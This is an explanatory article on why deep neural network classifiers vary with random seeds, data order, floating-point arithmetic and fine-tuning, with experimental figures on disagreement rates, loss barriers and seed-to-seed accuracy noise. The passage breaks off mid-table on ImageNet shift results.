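# Why deep neural network classifiers are sensitive to their training data and training procedure

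## What does it mean for a trained classifier to be brittle?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "dog", a voice recording "yes", an email "spam" or a molecule "toxic". Older classifiers relied on features that engineers designed by hand. A deep learning classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers using examples whose categories people already know. In a review of the field they helped to found, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) credited deep learning with record results in image and speech recognition, and noted that it had reached Android phones by 2012.

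A classifier is brittle when a small or irrelevant change produces a large change in its behaviour. A trained classifier learns its rules from examples, so those rules depend on the examples and on how the training happened to go. Much of this dependence is intended. It is a problem when the classifier depends on details that should make no difference, such as the order of the training examples or the background of a photograph.

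Sensitivity is not in itself a fault. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may differ greatly pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position, against similar backgrounds, may look nearly the same. A good classifier has to ignore the large difference and act on the small one. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a paper on deliberately altered inputs, states without qualification, "Normally trained neural networks are brittle." Whether that is fair depends on what changes and how one measures the response.

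### From labelled examples to a trained network

Suppose a network's task is to sort images into houses, cars, people and pets. Its builders collect many such images and label each one with its category. The network takes in an image as an array of pixel values and returns a score for each category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to get the highest score.

A loss function turns the gap between the actual scores and the desired ones into a single number. A common choice is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, the loss on that example is −log *p*. The loss is about 0.1 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.9) and about 4.6 for a confident wrong one (*p* = 0.01). Training searches for values of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, that make the average loss small. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical system might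 have hundreds of millions of weights.

The search goes downhill. For each weight, the procedure works out how much the loss would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The list of all these answers is the gradient, and the procedure moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

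Computing the exact gradient requires going through the whole training set at every step, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it instead. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes the purest form of the procedure, which picks one training example at random, computes the gradient for that example alone, takes a step, and repeats. Most practitioners use a mini-batch, a small random set of examples, which takes more computation per step but gives an estimate closer to the true gradient. The steps continue until the average loss stops falling.

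"Stochastic" means random, and the search also usually starts from random weights. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of image classifiers, lists the split between training and test data, the starting weights and the optimisation itself among the random factors in an experiment. All of these choices are determined by the random seed, a number that the programmer sets. With a different seed, the network starts from different weights and is trained on the examples in a different order.

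Training a simple classifier from random weights can still give a predictable result. A teaching program in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) starts a single artificial neuron this way, makes 500 passes through the data, and ends within 2.2 degrees of the direction a person had chosen by reasoning about the problem. But one neuron can only draw a straight line between two categories, while a deep network can fit the same examples in far more ways. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models can frequently disagree even when trained on the same dataset.

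A model's training pipeline is everything used to produce it: the dataset, the architecture (the layout of the network), the loss, the optimiser, the settings and the software. Each execution of the pipeline is called a training run and yields one model.

### What a good test score promises

Success on the training examples proves very little, because a network can memorise them. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an image network fitted more than a million photographs after their labels had been shuffled at random, which it could only do by memorising the labels. Builders therefore measure accuracy on a held-out test set, made up of examples from the same source that were not used in training. In the usual vocabulary, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a model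 generalises if its accuracy is high on both sets and overfits if its accuracy is high on the training set but low on the test set.

The test score estimates how often the classifier would be right on the whole population the test set was drawn from. If its true error rate is ε and the test set holds *n* random examples, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/*n*), which never exceeds 0.5/√*n*. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that about 10,000 test examples put the measured accuracy within one percentage point of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. A stricter bound that uses no approximation requires roughly 15,000. The margin shrinks as the classifier improves, and at 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples it is about 0.6 points.

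This guarantee is strong but narrow. It holds only for a single fixed classifier that nobody chose by looking at the test set. Dive into Deep Learning warns that if builders evaluate twenty candidates on the same test set, they may be unable to rule out that at least one received a misleading score. The guarantee also holds only for new examples from the same source, which practitioners call in-distribution. Because it covers only average accuracy, a score of 90% doesn't show which tenth of the cases the classifier gets wrong, whether those cases belong mostly to one group of people, or whether a second run of the same pipeline would produce a classifier that gets the same ones wrong.

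### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Two image collections recur in research on the subject, and CIFAR-10 is the smaller. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images from each class. Networks train on it quickly, so it suits experiments that need many runs. More than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 evaluations, according to a count in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

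ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's makers took categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and search engines, and had people check them. By August 2014 the collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. In most papers, though, "ImageNet" means the smaller set from the project's annual competition, which has 1,000 categories. The ImageNet website lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images for this set. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images.

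### What can change

The training procedure can change while the data stay the same, most simply through a new random seed. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained image networks to recognise whether objects are the same or different, then tested them on types of image that were not in the training data. All runs of a given network started from the same weights, pretrained on other data, so the runs differed only in how the examples were divided into batches. For one network, two of the five runs did substantially worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar types of image, as did one of the five runs for another network.

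The training data can also change. A laboratory may add new measurements and retrain, or discover that a few labels are wrong. Even if the data never changes, the training set is one of many samples the builders could have collected, and the network might have learned something slightly different from another one.

Or the model stays fixed and the inputs change, because people use it on material unlike the training set. This is distribution shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as

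*P*(*X*, *Y* | *E* = *e*ₛ) ≠ *P*(*X*, *Y* | *E* = *e*ₜ)

where *X* is the input, *Y* its label, *e*ₛ the source of the training data and *e*ₜ the setting in which the model has to work. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to find them in paintings. Inputs from such a different source are out-of-distribution.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients and took blood from healthy university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Such a rule, which works on data from the training source but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

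The textbook distinguishes shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input stays the same, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats. In label shift, the mix of categories changes, for instance because a disease becomes more common. In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, as with names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. If the training and test data can differ without limit, no training method can succeed, since every "cat" could become a "dog" while the pictures stayed the same. So it seems fair to call a failure under shift brittleness only when the right answer is still clear, as it is to people looking at a painted chair.

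The problem arises in images, speech and text. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that slightly shifting and rotating a picture can make an image classifier fail. Speech recognition has to ignore variations in pitch and accent, according to LeCun and colleagues. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a spam filter may catch every kind of spam seen so far, but spammers then write messages unlike any of them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model mislabels it.

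### How to measure it

The simplest measure is the spread of accuracy across runs. Researchers train the same pipeline several times with different seeds and report the range or standard deviation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and tested whether they gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. It converted the results to a learning score from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst seeds was usually small, with a median of 0.020 and a mean of 0.061, but it was 0.160 or more in a tenth of the conditions.

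LeCun and colleagues observed that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality, whatever the starting point. Quality here is an average over inputs, so two models can match on it and still give different answers to individual cases. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs that two models label differently.

Two classifiers that each choose between two categories and are each right on 900 of the same 1,000 cases can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 of them. They agree on every case if they make the same 100 errors, and disagree on 200 if they share no errors. With *k* shared errors, they disagree on 200 − 2*k* cases. If the errors were independent, the classifiers would share about 10 and disagree on about 180 cases. More categories complicate the formula, because two wrong answers can also differ from each other, but the classifiers still disagree on at most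 200 cases, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b*, the disagreement rate lies between |*a* − *b*| and (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*).

In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) retrained small networks on resampled versions of the same chemistry data. On BACE, a benchmark for the biological activity of molecules, average accuracy was 77.9%. Two retrainings differed in accuracy by 1.8 points on average and gave different labels to 16.1% of the test molecules. The bounds would have allowed anything from about 2% to about 44%. Across nine benchmarks, the accuracy gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 points and the disagreement rate from 8.0% to 21.8%. The largest training set had 4,658 molecules, so these figures may not apply to networks trained on a million photographs. Disagreement between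 retrained models is usually called churn in industry. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when the models perform equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same case.

Worst-group accuracy can show that a classifier fails on one group even when its overall accuracy is high. The evaluator splits the test set into groups, say by hospital or accent, computes accuracy within each, and keeps the lowest figure. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases belong to a common group and 50 to a rare one. A classifier that gets 890 of the common cases and 10 of the rare ones right is 90% accurate overall, with a worst-group accuracy of 20%. The estimate is less precise when the group is small. With 50 cases, the margin of error around that 20% is about 11 percentage points either way. Liu and colleagues describe a more general quantity, the highest average loss over a set of possible distributions.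 If the set contains one distribution for each group, this is the loss on the worst group.

Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on a test set from a different source than the training data. The results below are for one ImageNet classifier, a ViT-B network that *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) used as a starting point for improvements.

| Test images | Accuracy |
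|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs gathered to match the originals | 71.1% |
| Synthetic scenes that vary the object's size | 55.6% |
| Synthetic scenes that vary the object's rotation | 39.1% |
| Sketches | 35.4% |
| Synthetic scenes that vary the object's location | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because an earlier network mislabelled them | 16.0% |

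Figures like these reflect both how unfamiliar the test data is and how difficult it is. ImageNet-A consists of hard cases by design, so the 16.0% result on it is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

The synthetic scenes serve as stress tests, which check one required behaviour that the held-out test set does not. To test whether a classifier recognises a chair anywhere in the frame, for example, one can move the chair, keep the rest of the picture fixed and count the errors. The same stress test is worth running on several models from one pipeline, because models with equal held-out scores sometimes perform differently on it. A pipeline that can produce such models is underspecified.

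## Why do almost identical training runs produce different classifiers?

Randomness enters a training run at many points, and training amplifies the small differences it causes. This amplification matters more than the source of the randomness. In one experiment, changing a single starting weight in the tenth decimal place produced networks that disagreed on about a tenth of test images. Networks trained with entirely different random seeds disagreed almost exactly as often.

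### Sources of randomness

Some of the randomness is deliberate. Programmers draw the starting weights at random because neurons that started out identical would receive identical updates and all learn the same thing. They shuffle the examples before each pass through the training set (an epoch), which stops the network from fitting one label at a time. Augmentation randomly flips, crops or otherwise alters each training image to make the training set more varied. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step to discourage overfitting. A programmer can repeat these random choices by fixing the seeds of the random number generators.

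No seed controls the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits,

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

The exact value of −10²⁰ + 1 has 20 digits. The computer rounds it back to −10²⁰, and the 1 disappears.

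Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which keep only about seven digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the rounded total. The networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* that threads adding to the same memory location have to take turns, in no guaranteed order. Software libraries add more randomness. Many time several methods for an operation and keep whichever was fastest that time, and parallel processes that prepare the training data may deliver it out of order. The immediate effects are tiny. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a 0.003% difference in the output of one operation.

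### One bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen controlled each source of randomness separately, so they could vary one while holding the others fixed. For each condition, they trained a 14-layer residual network, a standard design for image classifiers, 100 times on CIFAR-10. The networks were about 90% accurate.

| What differed between runs | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
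| Order of examples | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 10.7% |
| Arithmetic in the GPU library | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% |

For the last row, they picked one weight at random in each run and changed it to the next number the 32-bit format can represent. The resulting networks had learned substantially different things. Averaging the predictions of two networks that began one bit apart raised accuracy by 1.8 points, the same gain as averaging two networks that differed in every random choice.

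Changing the last bit of a weight might move it from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs whose initial weights differed by a single bit, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After all 500 epochs, both networks were about 90% accurate.

These results explain why the rows of the table are so similar. Any source of randomness that changes even one weight sets off the same amplification, so a second source adds almost no further variation between runs.

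A little algebra shows how a gap can grow. Suppose two copies of a network train on the same batches and differ by a small amount δ in one weight. Each step changes the gap to roughly

δ_new ≈ (1 − ηh) δ

where η is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes. In a gently curved valley, *h* is positive, the factor is below 1 and the gap shrinks. On a ridge, *h* is negative and the gap grows, because the copies roll down opposite sides. The gap also grows in a valley so steep that ηh exceeds 2, since each step then lands further from the bottom than it started. With η = 0.1 and *h* = −1, the gap grows by 10% per step, and a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after about 240 steps.

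A linear model's loss forms a single bowl, so it has no ridges. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in linear models, no test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer, a layer of neurons between input and output, brought the instability back.

The formula is only a rough guide to deep networks. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) derives a version for many weights in which the distance between networks can grow exponentially, but finds that the distance between real networks did not grow exponentially over training. No one yet knows what determines the actual growth rate.

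Changing one bit does not always produce as much variation as changing everything. For a small network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Summers and Dinneen found a disagreement rate of 0.30% after one-bit changes and 0.56% when everything varied. On ImageNet, the rates were 20.6% and 20.7%.

### Starting weights or data order?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) summarises conflicting results about which source of randomness matters most. Fort and colleagues (2019), using a learning rate below the best value, found that starting weights affected disagreement between runs more than data order did. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the starting weights reduced disagreement and fixing the data order had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) reported that data order mattered more than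 starting weights.

If one altered bit produces nearly all the variation between runs, fixing only the starting weights or only the data order should barely reduce it. Jordan tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that it held for long training runs but not for short ones. In 4-epoch runs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.38 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.45 when everything varied. In 64-epoch runs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, and the difference was not statistically significant even with 4,000 runs.

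Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. In short runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, the rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Small initial differences apparently take time to grow to their full size, and until then, sources of larger initial differences have more effect. A low learning rate may act like a short run, which would account for Fort and colleagues' result but would not by itself explain why the other two groups contradict each other.

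Evidence from language models also suggests that one source of randomness is enough to produce different models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained several language models and averaged their outputs, which helps only if the models differ in useful ways. Varying either the data order or the starting weights alone gave most of the benefit.

Starting weights do have a special role when they prevent a network from learning at all. Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network for reading digits, 16 times, and four of the runs never got above 20% accuracy, which they attributed to the random starting weights. None of the runs failed when they fixed the seeds, although a fixed seed can also produce the same bad starting weights every time.

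Removing data augmentation, a source of randomness, can increase the variation between runs. Jordan trained some CIFAR-10 networks on the full dataset without augmentation and others on a fifth of the data with augmentation. Both groups averaged 87.5% accuracy, but for unknown reasons the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation.

### The butterfly experiment

Ordinary training adds new randomness at every step, which makes it hard to tell when two runs part ways. Kwok and colleagues removed that randomness and introduced a single disturbance at a time of their choosing:

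1. Choose the starting weights, either random or pretrained.
2. Train the network for *t* steps.
3. Make a copy and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
4. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Compare the finished networks.

Any difference at the end must come from the perturbation. As a check, the procedure was run without one and produced two identical networks. The experiment used two kinds of perturbation: one imitates a stray training step by following the gradient of an extra mini-batch, and the other adds random noise to the weights in all directions.

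Their main measure was the loss barrier. Take the two finished sets of weights, θ and θ′, and blend them in varying proportions. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend exceeds the same blend of the two networks' own losses:

barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

Here ℓ is the loss on the training data and α is the share of the first network in the blend. Kwok and colleagues evaluated the expression at 11 evenly spaced values of α. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2. A large barrier means that a hill in the loss separates the networks. If there is no barrier, they lie in the same valley, and averaging their weights gives a working network.

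For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a perturbation 0.01% of the size of the starting weights produced a large barrier when applied at the start of training. Perturbing a single weight was enough to produce one. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through, only perturbations about 10% of the size of the starting weights produced any barrier.

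A barrier between two networks could arise merely because their neurons are ordered differently. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering that would line up the two networks, and the barriers remained. A better search might still succeed, but the networks' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barriers were higher. This suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

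Summers and Dinneen's results appear to contradict the finding that the sensitive period is so short. Even when they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then switched on the randomness, accuracy varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. But they left the randomness on until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once. The studies also used different measures, and networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual images. Plausibly, the first steps largely determine which valley a network ends up in, and later randomness moves it around within that valley enough to change some of its predictions.

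Some training settings reduce the sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues got lower barriers by extending the learning-rate warm-up from 2% to 20% of training. Warm-up is the opening phase, in which the step size rises gradually from a small value. A wider network with 8 layers and a similar number of weights was more stable than the 20-layer one, but they changed width and depth together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Combining the wide, shallow network with the long warm-up worked better than either alone but did not remove the barriers from perturbations at the start of training. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, made training less stable than plain stochastic gradient descent. It is unclear whether larger batches and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) help, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

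### Fine-tuning

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude less sensitive to perturbations than new ones, as the rapid fall in sensitivity during training would suggest. They pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late point in pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% of the usual starting scale produced no measurable barrier between the two copies. The copies stayed in one valley even though their weights drifted apart, by almost the same distance whether the perturbation was 0.001% or 1%.

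More pretraining does not always make fine-tuning more stable. The same team fine-tuned versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the highest barriers. OLMo, a newer language model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that small disturbances do more harm, but they did not test this. A less stable model can still be more accurate. On one of those two BERT tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the most heavily pretrained version reached 91% accuracy after fine-tuning and the least pretrained one 84%.

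Fine-tuning BERT was known to give erratic results well before these experiments. To turn BERT into a classifier, a programmer adds a final layer with random weights and continues training on labelled examples, sometimes only a few thousand. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this 2,100 times across four datasets, varying only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. The two contributed about equally to the variation in performance. Within a dataset, some starting weights and some orders were consistently better than others, and some starting weights did well on several tasks. They proposed starting many runs and stopping the unpromising ones early.

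This remedy only helps if the runs that score best are really better. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. With the smaller model, the runs that scored best on one set of examples were barely better than average on another, so their high scores were mostly luck. Some runs of the larger model really were better than others.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) argued that failed runs suffer from vanishing gradients, where the signal used to update the earlier layers shrinks almost to nothing and training stalls. Earlier researchers had instead attributed the failures to small datasets, or to the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues attributed the remaining variation to runs that fit the training data equally well but perform differently on new examples. They recommended warming up the learning rate, training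 for longer with smaller steps, and using Adam's bias correction.

Bias correction keeps Adam's first steps from being too large. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, and the one in the denominator takes much longer to become accurate. With the usual settings and a steady gradient, the first uncorrected step is about 3 times too large, and the tenth is more than 6 times too large. Warm-up also keeps the early steps small, which fits the finding that early disturbances do the most damage.

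The problem persists in larger and newer models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found large differences in accuracy on several of the tasks. No seed was consistently best, not even 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky. Five seeds are too few to refute Dodge and colleagues' finding that some starting weights do well on several tasks. Such comparisons are rare for large models because each run is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out.

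Pretraining also depends on the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next word or word fragment probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models. This last convergence was faster in larger models. Predictions were more similar for common words than for rare ones.

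### What deterministic software can fix

Fixing the random seeds is not enough to make a training run repeatable. Pham and colleagues fixed all the seeds and trained one image network 16 times on the same machine, but the accuracies spanned 2.9 percentage points. Of the 901 practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% did not know or were unsure that software and hardware could cause any variation. Repeating a run exactly also requires loading the data in a guaranteed order and restricting the library to deterministic methods. Operations that have no deterministic GPU version must run on a single CPU thread, which is slow.

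In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much longer deterministic training takes than normal training on GPUs from 2016 to 2018. Across ten common image networks, it took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long. The largest slowdown was for a test network with unusually large filters, which took almost 7.5 times as long on the oldest GPU and about twice as long on the newest.

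Controlling only some of the sources of randomness does little to make training runs agree. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, Zhuang and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 14.7% when only the hardware and software varied and 14.9% when only the seeded choices did. Even a deterministic chip gives identical results only if it receives identical inputs in the same order. They demonstrated this on Google's TPU by putting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch. The order of the images within the batch then makes no mathematical difference, but it changes the order of the additions, and the trained networks still differed.

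Determinism helps with finding bugs, auditing how a model was made, and running experiments like the butterfly one, but it does not make the classifier less sensitive. A builder who holds everything fixed gets the same network each time, but that network is still one of many the pipeline could have produced. Correcting one label or updating one library would alter at least one weight, and the one-bit experiments suggest that the new network could then differ from the old one as much as if the seed had changed.

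Averaging predictions reduces the sensitivity. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, single networks disagreed with each other on 10.7% of images. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks, disagreed on 2.9% with ten members and 2.0% with twenty, but took ten and twenty times as much computation to train. Another method needs only one training run. It saves five copies of the network at different points in the run and averages their predictions. This reduced disagreement to 6.1%, and also averaging over flipped and cropped versions of each test image reduced it to 4.6%. Training takes no extra computation, but each prediction takes more.

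## How much do accuracy and individual decisions vary from run to run?

Two networks can disagree on a tenth of test images and still have almost the same accuracy. Fully trained CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their random seed usually score within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. Researchers have disputed whether this small variation means that some runs produce better classifiers or is noise from testing on a limited number of images. For well-trained networks tested on data similar to their training data, the evidence mostly favours noise. Individual decisions vary much more than accuracy, and for some patients or loan applicants the outcome depends on the seed.

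### Lucky seeds

David Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* measures how much the random seed affects accuracy. Its main experiment trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. The worst seed gave 89.01% and the best 90.83%.

Longer training did not remove the gap. In 500 runs of twice the length, accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs and the spread stayed constant from then on. Final accuracies ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, even though all runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights.

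Computer vision researchers often treat a gain of half a percentage point in ImageNet accuracy as a publishable advance. Picard worried that the field was selecting lucky seeds without noticing. Researchers try many small variations of a method, each of which has the same effect as drawing a new seed, and reviewers favour high scores. Picard therefore urged researchers to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

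The spread persisted after training had converged, but this is not enough to conclude, as Picard did, that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others". The totals from repeated rolls of two dice also keep the same spread, by chance alone.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If a seed really produces a better network, the network should also do well on images that were not used to choose it. Jordan tested this with 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs at each of four training lengths.

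| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs (untrained) | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared each network's accuracy on them. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some really were better. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. The 64-epoch networks averaged 94.42% on the full test set and a few seeds exceeded 95%, but choosing those seeds would have barely improved accuracy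 on new images.

### Independent errors

Jordan explains the remaining variation by showing that the fully trained networks make approximately independent errors. Some images are harder than others, but getting one image wrong hardly changes a network's chance of getting another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch networks correctly labelled one test image and 60.7% correctly labelled another. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five departed from such a prediction by more than 2 percentage points.

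Each image therefore acts like a biased coin that every run tosses once. If a share εᵢ of runs get image *i* wrong, the variance of that coin is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and the variance of the error rate on a test set of *n* images is

(1/*n*²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in the accuracy the networks would have on the whole population of images from which the test set was drawn. Variances add, so the standard deviation of this underlying accuracy is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.033. For the 4-epoch networks, the formula predicts 0.22 points and Jordan measured 0.56, so the same calculation gives an underlying standard deviation of 0.52 points.

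### Predicting the noise

A property called class-wise calibration makes it possible to predict the noise without training thousands of networks. Suppose 30 to 40% of independently trained networks label each image in some group "cat". If the networks are calibrated as a collection, 30 to 40% of those images are cats. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this holds approximately for networks trained with different seeds, though they did not prove why.

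Take a task with two classes, cats and dogs, and consider all the images that a share *q* of runs label "cat". By calibration, a share *q* of these images are cats. A run mislabels each cat with probability 1 − *q* and each dog with probability *q*, so the error rate on these images is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The variance of each image's coin is *q*(1 − *q*), whether it shows a cat or a dog. This is exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all images and dividing by the number of test images gives Jordan's formula for the variance in test accuracy between runs:

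variance ≈ err/(2*n*)

Here err is the average error rate. The formula leaves out real differences in quality between runs, which are usually tiny. With 6% error and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation of accuracy is √(0.06/20,000), or 0.17 percentage points. With 500 test cases it is 0.77 points, so two equally good runs could easily differ by a point.

Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula closely predicted the measured standard deviations (*R*² = 0.996). Jordan also proved that the variance with *k* classes is at least err/(*kn*).

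With any number of classes, noise can contribute a variance of at most err/(2*n*). If shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on of the runs choose each label, half the error rate equals the coin's variance plus three times the sum of *q*ₐ*q*ᵦ*q*ᵧ over all sets of three different classes, and that sum is never negative. For Picard's 10,000 short runs, which had about 10% error, this limits the standard deviation from noise to 0.22 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.23 points, so noise could account for most of it.

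Picard was therefore right that changing the seed can produce a difference in accuracy large enough to publish. According to Jordan, less than a percentage point separated the two best methods for most of CIFAR-10's history. Researchers comparing two pipelines need to average over several runs, or at least estimate the noise. But training the same pipeline many times and keeping the highest-scoring network usually raises the score without improving the classifier.

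### When some runs really are better

Jordan found exceptions to this rule, including BERT-Large, the larger of two fine-tuned BERT models. The standard deviation of its test accuracy was 2.24 points, and that of its underlying accuracy was an estimated 2.08 points. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

An overly high learning rate also makes runs differ in their underlying accuracy. When Jordan doubled the rate from its best value on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in underlying accuracy rose fivefold. Average accuracy began to fall at the same learning rate. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that keeps underlying accuracy about the same across runs.

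Shifted data is a more troubling exception, because ordinary test scores don't reveal how much accuracy varies on it. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 71.0%, and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied on five kinds of test data.

| Test data | Standard deviation of underlying accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, matching new photographs | 0.071 points |
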